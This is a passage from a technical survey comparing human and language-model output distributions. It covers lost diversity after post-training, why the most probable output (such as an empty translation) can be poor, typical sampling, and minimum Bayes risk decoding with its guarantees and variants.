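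Kang and colleagues also propose a *tandem* method, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. On Reddit, this lowered MAUVE only slightly, to between 0.92 and 0.93. The dialogue acts were closer to people's than with any single model, at 0.28 for three-turn sequences. Results on MultiWOZ depended heavily on the base model, with a MAUVE of 0.87 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.40 for Qwen3-14B. When a post-trained model also wrote the candidates, MAUVE fell to 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on MultiWOZ, so the human-like variety came from the base model.

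### Repetition in answers to users

Fewer studies compare people and models on the requests that assistants normally receive. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. It measured similarity with text embeddings, which gave responses to unrelated requests a score of 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same self-help motto word for word.

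Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are far too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In the original data, responses to the same request that expressed different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. A real effect seems to remain, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

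Neither paper has a usable set of human answers. In the newer data, 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity and might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) do have a human reference in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled every idea, human or generated, with one of seven motivations and one of seven types of method.

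Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. The total variation distance between the human and model distributions was 0.35 to 0.52 for motivations and 0.21 to 0.39 for methods. Letting a model reason at length before answering increased the mismatch. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% and the distance from 0.38 to 0.59.

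Published papers are a selected sample of researchers' ideas, since authors revise their ideas and reviewers reject many of them. Asking a model for gaps across several papers may also encourage it to connect them, although its preference for doing so persisted under alternative prompts. The study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the mismatch comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause of the repetition open.

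### What the lost variety consisted of

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss of diversity is largely harmless. They find that post-training suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and makes answers longer, so that one answer covers what several base-model answers did. If a base model suggests one remedy for jet lag per answer and a post-trained model lists all of them every time, the answers become more alike, but the user loses nothing. They found little evidence that post-training suppresses useful information. With suitable examples and hints in the prompt, base models could also produce answers that were as similar to a post-trained model's answers as those answers were to each other.

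This counterargument is strong when an answer can hold several suggestions, but weaker when each output is a single item, such as a joke or a research idea. In the trip-planning dialogues, post-trained models imitated people poorly because they packed everything into one message.

Post-trained models can vary too much as well as too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's chance by the human one. In the email example, two people use the same greeting 52% of the time and two samples from the model do so 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.6. On survey questions, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where partial similarity also counted, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74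 to 1.64, so some varied more than human programmers.

Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. This is expected because the gap between the two chances of agreement can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence of people from the model, which this training reduces. So developers who have human data and want to match it can reverse the narrowing. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a match, though, because a model that swapped the human frequencies of "Hi" and "Hello" would also have a ratio of 1.

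Prompting can recover some of the missing variety without more training. *Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for several responses together with their probabilities, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many answers to compare this prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

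### Better at acceptance, worse at production

A post-trained model can be a better guide to what people accept but a worse guide to what they write. Suppose people always write acceptable refusals, and a base model matches them except that 10% of its replies are garbled. Its total variation distance from people is 0.10, and readers reject 10% of its replies. A post-trained model that always gives one stock refusal, which people write 20% of the time, has a distance of 0.80, but readers reject none of its replies. The distance limits how much more often readers can reject a model's replies than people's, but post-training determines how the replies differ, and it can move them away from what people write and towards what readers like.

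The evidence that this happens is fairly good for production, at least in conversation. Kang and colleagues' perplexity results all support this, as do most of their other measures. The evidence for acceptance is more indirect. In the comparison of research ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers for specificity (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3) and for avoiding boilerplate, although its motivations were at a distance of 0.35 from theirs. But the judge was another language model.

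Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which human judges picked a GPT model over a real person as the human 70% of the time. The model was more convincing than people, but it was still distinguishable from them, because a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. A system that always gives the most typical human reply can win such a test because real people's replies vary.

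Post-training also fits the model to the taste of particular raters, who may not be the application's readers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating where raters disagreed or the responses were similar in quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, since correlations shrink when there is less difference to detect. But small errors in the reward matter, because dividing by β magnifies them.

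An application that shows each user one answer therefore has reason to sample from a post-trained model, while a method that needs a stand-in for a panel of human writers has reason to use a base model. In either case, the post-trained model's probabilities for individual answers are not acceptance rates. In the example with two replies and a 60% preference for one, the post-trained model gives the other a probability of 2%, although every reader would accept it.

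## Is the most probable output the most acceptable one?

An application that shows each user one answer often picks the output with the highest probability under the model, called the *mode* of the distribution. Under the human production distribution, the mode is the text that the largest share of people would write word for word. In the email example, that is "Hi", which nobody would object to. With longer outputs, the mode can be far worse than a random sample.

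### Searching for the mode

No program can check every possible output. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more texts of 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding avoids this search by taking the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time, and the most probable way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.8 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of at most 0.18, while the most probable sentence starting with "A" has a probability of 0.32.

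Beam search keeps a limited number of partial texts, called the beam size. At each step it extends every unfinished text with every token in the vocabulary, then keeps only the texts with the highest total log-probability. It stops when the best text it has kept is complete. With a beam size of 2, it would keep both openings in the example and could find the better sentence.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. In the survey's test of an English–German system, quality peaked at a beam size of 10, and larger beams produced translations that were too short. If there were only search errors, larger beams would have kept improving the translations.

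### The empty translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a neural network's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

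| Search | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences. Beam search gave decent results only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, missing it for 53.6% of sentences even with a beam size of 100.

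The empty translation has an advantage because its probability is just the chance of the end token at the first step, while a full translation's probability has a factor for every token. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example from a Chinese–English model (MAP decoding is another name for choosing the mode). For a headline about a bomb in Thailand, the model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91 and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." a log-probability of −9.60. If these are natural logarithms, the model would produce the empty translation only once in about 2,700 samples, but the empty translation is still about five times as probable as the good sentence.

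The problem is worse for longer sentences. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. Requiring a minimum length of a quarter of the source didn't solve the problem, because many translations were then only 30% to 50% of the source's length. Dividing the log-probability by the length worked better. On the part of the test set where they could run this search, it raised the exact search's BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary beam search scored 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models had a basic flaw in that they didn't properly account for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning.

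### The model or the decision rule?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, mainly blame the decision to look for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then compared human translations, ancestral samples and beam search outputs. The samples mostly reproduced the lengths, word frequencies and word order of the human data well. Beam search outputs differed more from the human data and were usually too short.

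Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to see how the models spread their probability. On news text, the distinct translations in those samples together held only 7% to 9% of the probability for the German models. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they held less than 1%. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for just under half of the German test sentences and for 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. The empty translation, when it appeared at all, appeared about once per 1,000 samples. They argue that a single text with so little probability is almost no guide to the distribution, and that choosing it is close to arbitrary.

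This is a good argument against judging a model by its mode, but it doesn't rule out faults in the rest of the distribution. Matching average lengths and word counts is a weak test, since a bad translation can have a normal length and normal words. On the German test sets, single samples scored 23.6 on METEOR, another similarity score, and beam search scored 37.1. Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect model, because one random human translation also differs from another, but nobody measured how large that part is. Using the human reference to pick the best of 30 samples raised the score to 38.3. The distribution therefore contained good translations, and the difficulty was picking them out. Eikema and Aziz proposed MBR decoding for this.

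### Why a good distribution can have an odd mode

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it will never happen in practice. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is 8%.

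Similarly, writers often make the most common word choice, but hardly any do so at every point in a long text. The negative log-probability of a long sequence is nearly always close to its average, which is the entropy. For 100 tosses of the coin, the average is 67.3 nats and the standard deviation is about 2. The sequence of 100 heads has a negative log-probability of only 51.1 nats, eight standard deviations below the average.

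The coin example shows that the most probable output can be unrepresentative of what people write, but not that readers would reject it. A translation that uses the most common wording throughout may be excellent, but a story written that way is probably dull.

### How probable is well-rated text?

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned this idea into a claim about readers, the *expected information hypothesis*. The information content of a text is its negative log-probability, I(y) = −log q(y), and the entropy H(q) is the average information content of the model's samples. If q is a good model of human text, the hypothesis says that text people perceive as human-like should usually satisfy

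H(q) − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H(q) + ε

for some margin ε. The reasoning is that text with too much information is hard to process, and text with too little is boring.

They tested this with two language models, GPT-2 on stories and BART on news summaries. They generated the texts with seven decoding strategies: ancestral, top-k and nucleus sampling, greedy decoding, beam search, a variant of beam search that favours diverse outputs, and MBR. Five people rated 200 examples per strategy for each task on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples and set ε to one standard deviation.

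Human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to be much too probable. Texts inside the interval had significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. This supports the half of the hypothesis about text with too little information. The study provides little evidence about text with too much, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the interval allows. It also can't separate the effect of low information from the effect of faults that come with it, such as the repetition that beam search often causes in stories. If a model's entropy is higher than its log loss on human text, as Cao and colleagues found for long continuations, the interval is centred on text less probable than human writing.

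*Locally typical sampling* applies the idea to each token. The sampler computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how close their negative log-probability is to that entropy. It keeps the top-ranked tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold τ, then rescales their probabilities and samples one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.21 nats, and the token with probability 0.25 ranks first because its negative log-probability, 1.39, is closest to that value. With τ = 0.2 the sampler keeps only that token and drops the most probable one, while with τ = 0.95 it keeps all four.

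The methods received nearly the same ratings in *Locally Typical Sampling*. On a scale from 1 to 5, stories from every sampler averaged between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02, and human stories averaged 4.12. On news summaries, beam search had the highest average (4.35, against 4.31 for human summaries and 4.32 for the better typical-sampling setting). The beam search summaries had a perplexity of 1.39 under the model, compared with 10.29 for the human summaries. Raters therefore gave high scores to summaries that were far more probable than what people usually write, which is hard to reconcile with the expected information hypothesis as a general rule.

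For post-trained models, the same reasoning leads to a trade-off. Post-training aims for a model in which the log-probability of a text is log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β, minus a constant for each prompt. If samples have nearly constant log-probability, the two terms must add up to about the same total, so a higher reward goes with a lower probability under the base model. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves a version of this for averages over large collections of samples. The result doesn't rule out a single text with both a high reward and a high probability under the base model.

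### Are modes sound once the bad ones are gone?

Yoshida and colleagues defend the search for probable text, arguing that even a perfect model can have a bad mode (its most probable output) because of a tiny amount of noise in the training data. Suppose a paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, and a share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each bad output then has a probability of ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, so the mode is bad whenever ε is above about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a sampler will almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search always will. With only 20 good outputs, as there might be when translating a short sentence, the mode is good until ε reaches a third.

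Other noise harms random samples rather than the most probable output. If writers misspell each word with 10% probability, a random 100-word story contains ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one.

The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with the base model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions. Guanaco's most probable output was often a piece of the prompt. The instructions for which LLaMA's most probable output wasn't empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, as expected from the argument about variety.

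Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a translation model and a story model, these outputs were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. The exact search was too slow for more than 12 tokens, so this is weak evidence about paragraphs. For LLaMA-7B, they used an approximate search that adds a term to each partial text's score:

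log p(text so far) + log P(the finished output will be good | text so far).

A small classifier estimates the second probability. Human raters preferred the outputs of this search to those of ordinary beam search by 55.0% to 30.5%. However, the classifier learned what counts as good from a reward model that scored general quality. The result therefore shows that high probability combines well with a separate signal of acceptability, but removing only the empty and repetitive outputs might not be enough.

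### Where high probability still signals quality

Whether the most probable output is the most acceptable one depends heavily on how many good answers a task allows. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. Human editors correct a sentence in fairly similar ways, while translators differ much more. In grammar correction, larger beams did not make the output worse, and beam search always found the mode, the most probable output, at beam sizes above 10. The most probable correction held 40% of the probability on average, whereas even the 1,000 most probable translations together seldom held half.

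A probability of 40% is also high enough to make the earlier limit on rejection rates useful. If readers reject at most 13% of samples, the rejection rate for a text with that probability is at most 0.13/0.4, or about 33%.

Translation lies in between, and beam search remains a reasonable method for it with language models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports consistently better translations from a beam size of 5 than from sampling at a temperature of 0.7. However, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that beam search with a 7-billion-parameter model did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one that a learned quality metric scored highest. They then trained the model to make the log-probabilities of its translations correlate with the metric's scores. After that, beam search did about as well as picking the best of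 100 samples from the retrained model. Human raters compared 200 English–Chinese translations from before and after the training, and preferred the new one in 106 cases and the old one in 32. Probability became a better guide to acceptability here because the training used a metric that had learned from human ratings.

In the broadest recent test on questions with checkable answers, *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, most clearly in MATH500, a set of maths problems. The main exception was base models on an instruction-following test, where more probable answers were less likely to be correct.

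That result compares answers to different questions, but a decoder has to choose between answers to the same question. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. Changing a method's settings usually made the answers more probable without reliably making them more accurate, and the same was true of *sharpened* sampling, which favours whole texts to which the model assigns high probability. The 32 answers were all sampled at a low temperature, so few were very improbable, and the test can't show whether probability would help to filter those out.

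Some of the correlation across questions may only reflect difficulty or length. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found that longer outputs from an instruction-tuned Gemma model had lower log-probabilities on every task, so ranking by raw probability favours short answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, under some assumptions, that if a model predicts one long sequence accurately and confidently, it must give very low perplexity to another sequence that it gets wrong.

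Probability may be more useful for rejecting bad answers than for choosing the best one. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) labelled answers to maths and common-sense questions as correct if their log-probability exceeded a threshold. The accuracy of the labels rose quickly as the threshold increased to about −2.5, then levelled off between −2.5 and −1.0. A minimum probability would therefore remove many bad answers. It would not remove an empty output when that is the most probable output, so a system needs a separate check for empty outputs.

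## When does picking the output most similar to the others work?

MBR decoding usually avoids empty outputs without a special check, because it scores each output by its similarity to the others the model might have written, and an empty output isn't similar to any of them.

### The algorithm

For one input, MBR decoding has four steps:

1. Draw a set of candidates from the model, usually with truncation or a low temperature so that most of them are good.
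2. Draw a set of pseudo-references from the model, with a sampler that stays closer to its full distribution.
3. Score each candidate against every pseudo-reference with the utility function, and average the scores.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Comparing 100 candidates with 100 pseudo-references takes 10,000 comparisons per input. Many systems use the same samples for both sets, but Bertsch and colleagues explain that separate sets can help, because the pseudo-references should represent the whole range of likely outputs while the candidates only need to cover the good ones. An earlier study of news summaries found that MBR decoding did worse than beam search when the candidates included all the pseudo-references. Bertsch and colleagues used the same data, summariser and utility function but drew 30 separate candidates at a temperature of 0.5. MBR decoding then scored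 46.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, compared with 43.2 for beam search.

Suppose a translation model can produce only five outputs for a sentence. Three are good paraphrases, with a utility of 0.8 between any two. The empty string has a utility of 0 with the other four outputs, and a poor translation has a utility of 0.2 with each paraphrase. Every output has a utility of 1 with itself.

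| Output | Model probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase A | 0.22 | 0.554 |
| Paraphrase B | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase C | 0.18 | 0.546 |
| Poor translation | 0.15 | 0.270 |
| Empty string | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The figure for paraphrase A is

0.22 · 1 + 0.20 · 0.8 + 0.18 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.15 · 0.2 = 0.554.

The empty string is the most probable output, but it has the lowest expected utility, below even the poor translation, because the utility gives partial credit for similar wording. If the utility were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, each output's expected utility would equal its probability, and MBR decoding would return the empty string.

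A real system estimates these averages from samples. With 100 pseudo-references, paraphrase A leads the empty string by nearly four standard errors but leads paraphrase B by only about a third of a standard error. Chance therefore largely determines which paraphrase wins, but this does no harm if readers would accept any of them.

Bertsch and colleagues point out that averaging similarities is also a standard way to estimate how crowded a region is. MBR decoding can therefore be seen as searching for the peak of a smoothed distribution, in which similar texts pool their probability. In the refusal example, suppose two longer refusals have a utility of 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with the stock sentence. A longer refusal then scores 0.58 and the stock sentence 0.50, even though the stock sentence is over 300 times as probable as any one longer refusal.

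### What a mismatch can cost

Let U_p(h) be candidate h's average utility over what people write, and U_q(h) its average over what the model writes. Let h* be the best candidate by U_p and ĥ the best by U_q. The cost of choosing with the model is

U_p(h*) − U_p(ĥ) = [U_p(h*) − U_q(h*)] + [U_q(h*) − U_q(ĥ)] + [U_q(ĥ) − U_p(ĥ)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because ĥ has the highest average utility under the model. Each of the other two is the difference between one output's average utilities under the two distributions. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, neither difference can exceed the total variation distance D, so the loss in average utility is at most 2D.

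Sampling adds to this. For K candidates and n pseudo-references drawn independently of them, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) puts every estimate within

s = √(log(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The total cost is then at most 2D + 2s. With 100 candidates, 100 pseudo-references and 95% confidence, 2s is about 0.41, and 400 pseudo-references halve it to 0.20.

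For long texts, D is probably close to 1 because small errors at each token accumulate. The bound then allows any loss, so it can't explain why MBR decoding works on whole sentences and summaries.

### Why a rough match can be enough

The choice between two candidates depends only on the difference between their scores. Dropping the middle bracket, which is never positive, and combining the other two gives

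cost ≤ Σ [p(r) − q(r)] · [u(h*, r) − u(ĥ, r)].

If a text r gives both candidates the same utility, it adds nothing to this sum, however wrong the model's probability for it is.

Suppose people translate the sentence in the example with paraphrase A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and never write the other two outputs. The total variation distance is 0.42, so the first bound on the loss is 0.84. C has the highest average score over the human translations, 0.90, and A, the model's choice, scores 0.84, so the actual loss is 0.06. The second bound is 0.068. The empty string and the poor translation together have 40% of the model's probability, but they don't affect the choice between A and C because both paraphrases score the same against each of them.

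How similar the errors are to one another matters more than their total probability. Suppose a model gives 40% of its probability to many wordings of the correct translation, which have a utility of 0.8 with one another, and 60% to errors. If the errors have a utility of only 0.2 with everything, including one another, a correct wording scores 0.44 and an error about 0.20, so a correct wording is picked. If the errors are all wordings of the same mistranslation, with a utility of 0.8 among themselves, the mistranslation scores 0.56 and is picked instead. In both cases, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and that of people who always translate correctly is at least 0.6.

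In the blurred-copy picture, a base model's excess probability is spread thinly over many different outputs, so MBR decoding should cope well with it. MBR decoding doesn't protect against systematic errors, such as a strong preference for translating an idiom literally.

### What the published guarantees assume

Ichihara and colleagues proved a guarantee that uses the Wasserstein distance instead of the total variation distance. Shifting probability from one text to a similar one adds little to the Wasserstein distance. In the five-output example, this lowers the bound only from 0.84 to 0.75, because most of the surplus probability is on outputs that are unlike anything people write.

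The sampling error also includes a term of (36/n) · √(d log d), where d is the number of dimensions in the utility's numerical representation of a text. At a common size of 768 dimensions, this term exceeds the largest possible loss, 1, until n reaches about 2,600. The paper's simulations used d = 4. The proof also treats the best possible output as one of the candidates, so it leaves out the loss when the sampler never produces a good output.

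Ichihara and colleagues get a second guarantee, with no distance term, by assuming that the model is a list of |D| outputs drawn at random from the human distribution. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√|D|. Because their analysis holds the input fixed, |D| has to count human outputs for that one input, and a training corpus usually has at most one. They instead describe |D| as the size of the training dataset, which would make the error tiny.

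They say the assumption isn't meant to describe real models, and argue that real models are probably better than such a list, which would make the result an informal worst case. A neural network generalises far better than a list with one entry, but it can have systematic errors that random draws from people wouldn't have, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

Ichihara and colleagues also compare MBR decoding with choosing the most probable output. With enough samples, their upper bound on the loss is smaller for MBR decoding, but this doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller, especially as they haven't shown that either bound is tight. In the version of the bounds that keeps the distance between the human and model distributions, the distance term is the same for both methods. These bounds therefore don't explain why MBR decoding would tolerate a mismatch between the distributions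 better than choosing the most probable output, though the cancellation between similar candidates does.

### A test with human references

The experiment by Ohashi and colleagues shows how close the match needs to be in practice. They used 2019 models to translate 1,000 news sentences between English and German or Russian. For each sentence, they drew 100 candidates with epsilon sampling, kept these fixed, and varied only the sampler for the 100 pseudo-references. Earlier comparisons had changed both sets together or only the candidates, which hid the effect of the pseudo-references.

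To measure how anomalous a human reference looked, they represented each text by its 100 utility scores against the candidates. The human reference and the pseudo-references then become points in the same space. One anomaly score is the average distance from the human reference to its k nearest pseudo-references. Another, the local outlier factor, also considers how tightly those neighbours are packed. The utility was COMET-22, a translation metric trained on human ratings, and the same metric judged the final translations. These are the results for German to English:

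| Sampler for pseudo-references | Average similarity to human reference | Anomaly score, k = 25 | Quality of chosen translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 78.0 | 0.27 | 86.04 |
| Epsilon, same samples as candidates | 82.2 | 0.35 | 85.89 |
| Epsilon, new samples | 82.2 | 0.33 | 85.87 |
| Ancestral | 60.5 | 0.39 | 85.82 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 83.2 | 0.39 | 85.69 |
| Beam search | 83.0 | 0.41 | 85.62 |

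The two samplers whose texts were most similar to the human reference gave the worst results. In all four translation directions, higher average similarity went with lower quality. Pseudo-references therefore seem to need enough variety that a human translation would fit in among them, but they don't need to be the best translations.

The anomaly scores predicted quality much better, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 at k = 25 and 0.83 to 1.00 for the local outlier factor at k = 50. When Ohashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older version of the metric, the correlations at k = 25 were 0.89 to 1.00.

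These figures are less impressive than they look, because each correlation ranks only six settings, two of which are the same sampler. A correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. A random ranking of six items has a 1 in 120 chance of doing at least that well, and the researchers tried eleven anomaly scores. The four directions also share the same samplers and similar models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

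The anomaly score at k = 25 also leaves out the other 75 pseudo-references, so a human reference can look normal even if most samples are nothing like it. At k = 100, the correlation collapsed. Ohashi and colleagues conclude that the pseudo-references don't all have to be close to the human reference. Their test therefore supports the assumption that human translations lie near a reasonably dense group of samples, which is weaker than assuming that the two distributions match. This fits the argument that scattered errors largely cancel out.

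For German to English, even the worst sampler beat ordinary beam search by 1.24 points, about three times the gap between the best and worst samplers. But the same metric served as the utility, the evaluation measure and the basis of the anomaly scores, so an error that it misses would not show up in any of the results. People might not see the same improvement, because MBR decoding can exploit faults in its metric.

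### Giving some samples more weight

Ordinary MBR decoding gives every sample equal weight. Jinnai and colleagues instead weighted each distinct sample by the model's probability for it, which improved the BLEU score in 43 of 56 translation settings. Twelve of the 13 exceptions used ancestral sampling.

A likely reason is that weighting texts by their model probability q(y) counts that probability twice. Under ancestral sampling, a long text's chance of being in the sample is already roughly proportional to q(y). Multiplying by q(y) again makes its expected weight roughly proportional to q(y)², so the method favours the most probable texts instead of estimating the model distribution more accurately. This can help if the extra weight goes to good texts. On a task of describing restaurants from structured data, however, the weighting lowered BLEU from 22.3 to 16.1 with 64 samples, which Jinnai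 and colleagues attribute to poor samples.

Weights could also correct a known fault in the model distribution, such as a preference for short outputs. Jinnai and colleagues multiplied each text's weight by a factor that grew with its length, and this version beat ordinary MBR decoding in 47 of the 56 settings. But when Bertsch and colleagues reweighted samples to correct for length in news summaries, one form of the correction lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.7 to 44.3. They suspect that the reweighted average was too noisy. When a few samples receive most of the weight, the estimate is nearly as noisy as one from a small sample.

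Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, keep the usual substitution but split the MBR score into four components and vary the weight of each. One component measures how similar a pseudo-reference is to the candidates as a group, and a higher weight on it reduces the influence of outliers. In 12 translation tests, results improved steadily as this weight increased, both with BLEU and with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words. Each metric was used both to choose outputs and to evaluate them. Reducing the influence of outliers should help against scattered errors, but it would give a widely shared error even more influence.

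### Averaging over several models

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* notes that few papers on the method consider whether the model is a good substitute for the target distribution. To address this, it draws samples from several versions of the model, each with somewhat different parameters. A system can then either pool all the samples and compare every pair, or score outputs within each model's own samples and add up the results, which takes fewer comparisons.

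Averaging helps when the models make different errors, but it doesn't remove the part of an error that they all share. Suppose people write "Hello" 40% of the time, one model writes it 90% of the time, and another 20%. The models' total variation distances from people are 0.5 and 0.2, but an equal mixture writes "Hello" 55% of the time, so its distance is only 0.15. If the second model instead wrote "Hello" 80% of the time, the mixture would write it 85% of the time, and its distance would be 0.45, the average of the two models' distances.

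Across the translation experiments, using several models instead of one helped more when their outputs differed more. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained further on English–German translation, the COMET score rose from 76.6 with one model to 77.4 with four versions from the same training run and 77.9 with four models from separate runs. The number of comparisons was the same throughout. For a translation model trained from scratch, versions from a single run made almost no difference, while separate runs raised BLEU from 24.3 to 24.7. On one summarisation dataset, neither approach scored higher on word overlap than a single model with standard training.

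Combining three different prompted models raised BLEU on a German–English task from an average of 24.6 to 29.1. But the combination used three times as many samples and nine times as many comparisons, so greater variety among the models may explain only part of the gain.

A system can also use expected utility to decide when to decline to answer. In a German–English experiment, answering only the inputs with the highest expected utility raised quality when the samples came from ancestral sampling, but failed completely when they were beam search outputs from a single model. Beam search outputs tend to be alike, so their agreement is probably weak evidence that they are right.

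### When good answers come in several kinds

A customer whose router keeps dropping the connection might want either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement. Suppose half the samples are steps and half are emails, and the utility is 0.6 between two samples of the same kind and 0.1 between two of different kinds. A reply that mixes steps and email has a utility of 0.4 with every sample. The mixture therefore averages 0.4 and a good set of steps averages 0.35, so MBR decoding returns the mixture. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* gives a similar example in which the prompt called for exactly one format.

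To see how common the problem is, the researchers built 3,000 sets of responses that varied in purpose, emotion or format, with 25 responses of each kind. The response that MBR decoding chose from the whole set was also the best of its own kind in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings.

Three changes to the utility function each made the chosen text more likely to be the best of its kind. The first, which helped least, ignores similarities below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the mixed reply about the router would score 0 and the steps would score 0.30. The second sorts the samples into clusters and applies MBR decoding within the largest. The third gives more weight to comparisons between texts of the same kind.

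The results were less consistent on real instructions, with a 13-billion-parameter model and a language model as judge. On single questions from MT-Bench, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, a gain of 11 answers out of 80. The threshold slightly lowered the win rate on follow-up questions and on another benchmark. Clustering improved all three results, but by no more than 3.7 points.

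These methods depend on the model producing each kind of answer as often as people would. If most people would send the email but the model usually writes steps, choosing from the largest cluster returns a well-written answer of the wrong kind. Post-trained models often distort these proportions in conversation, as the comparison of dialogue acts showed.

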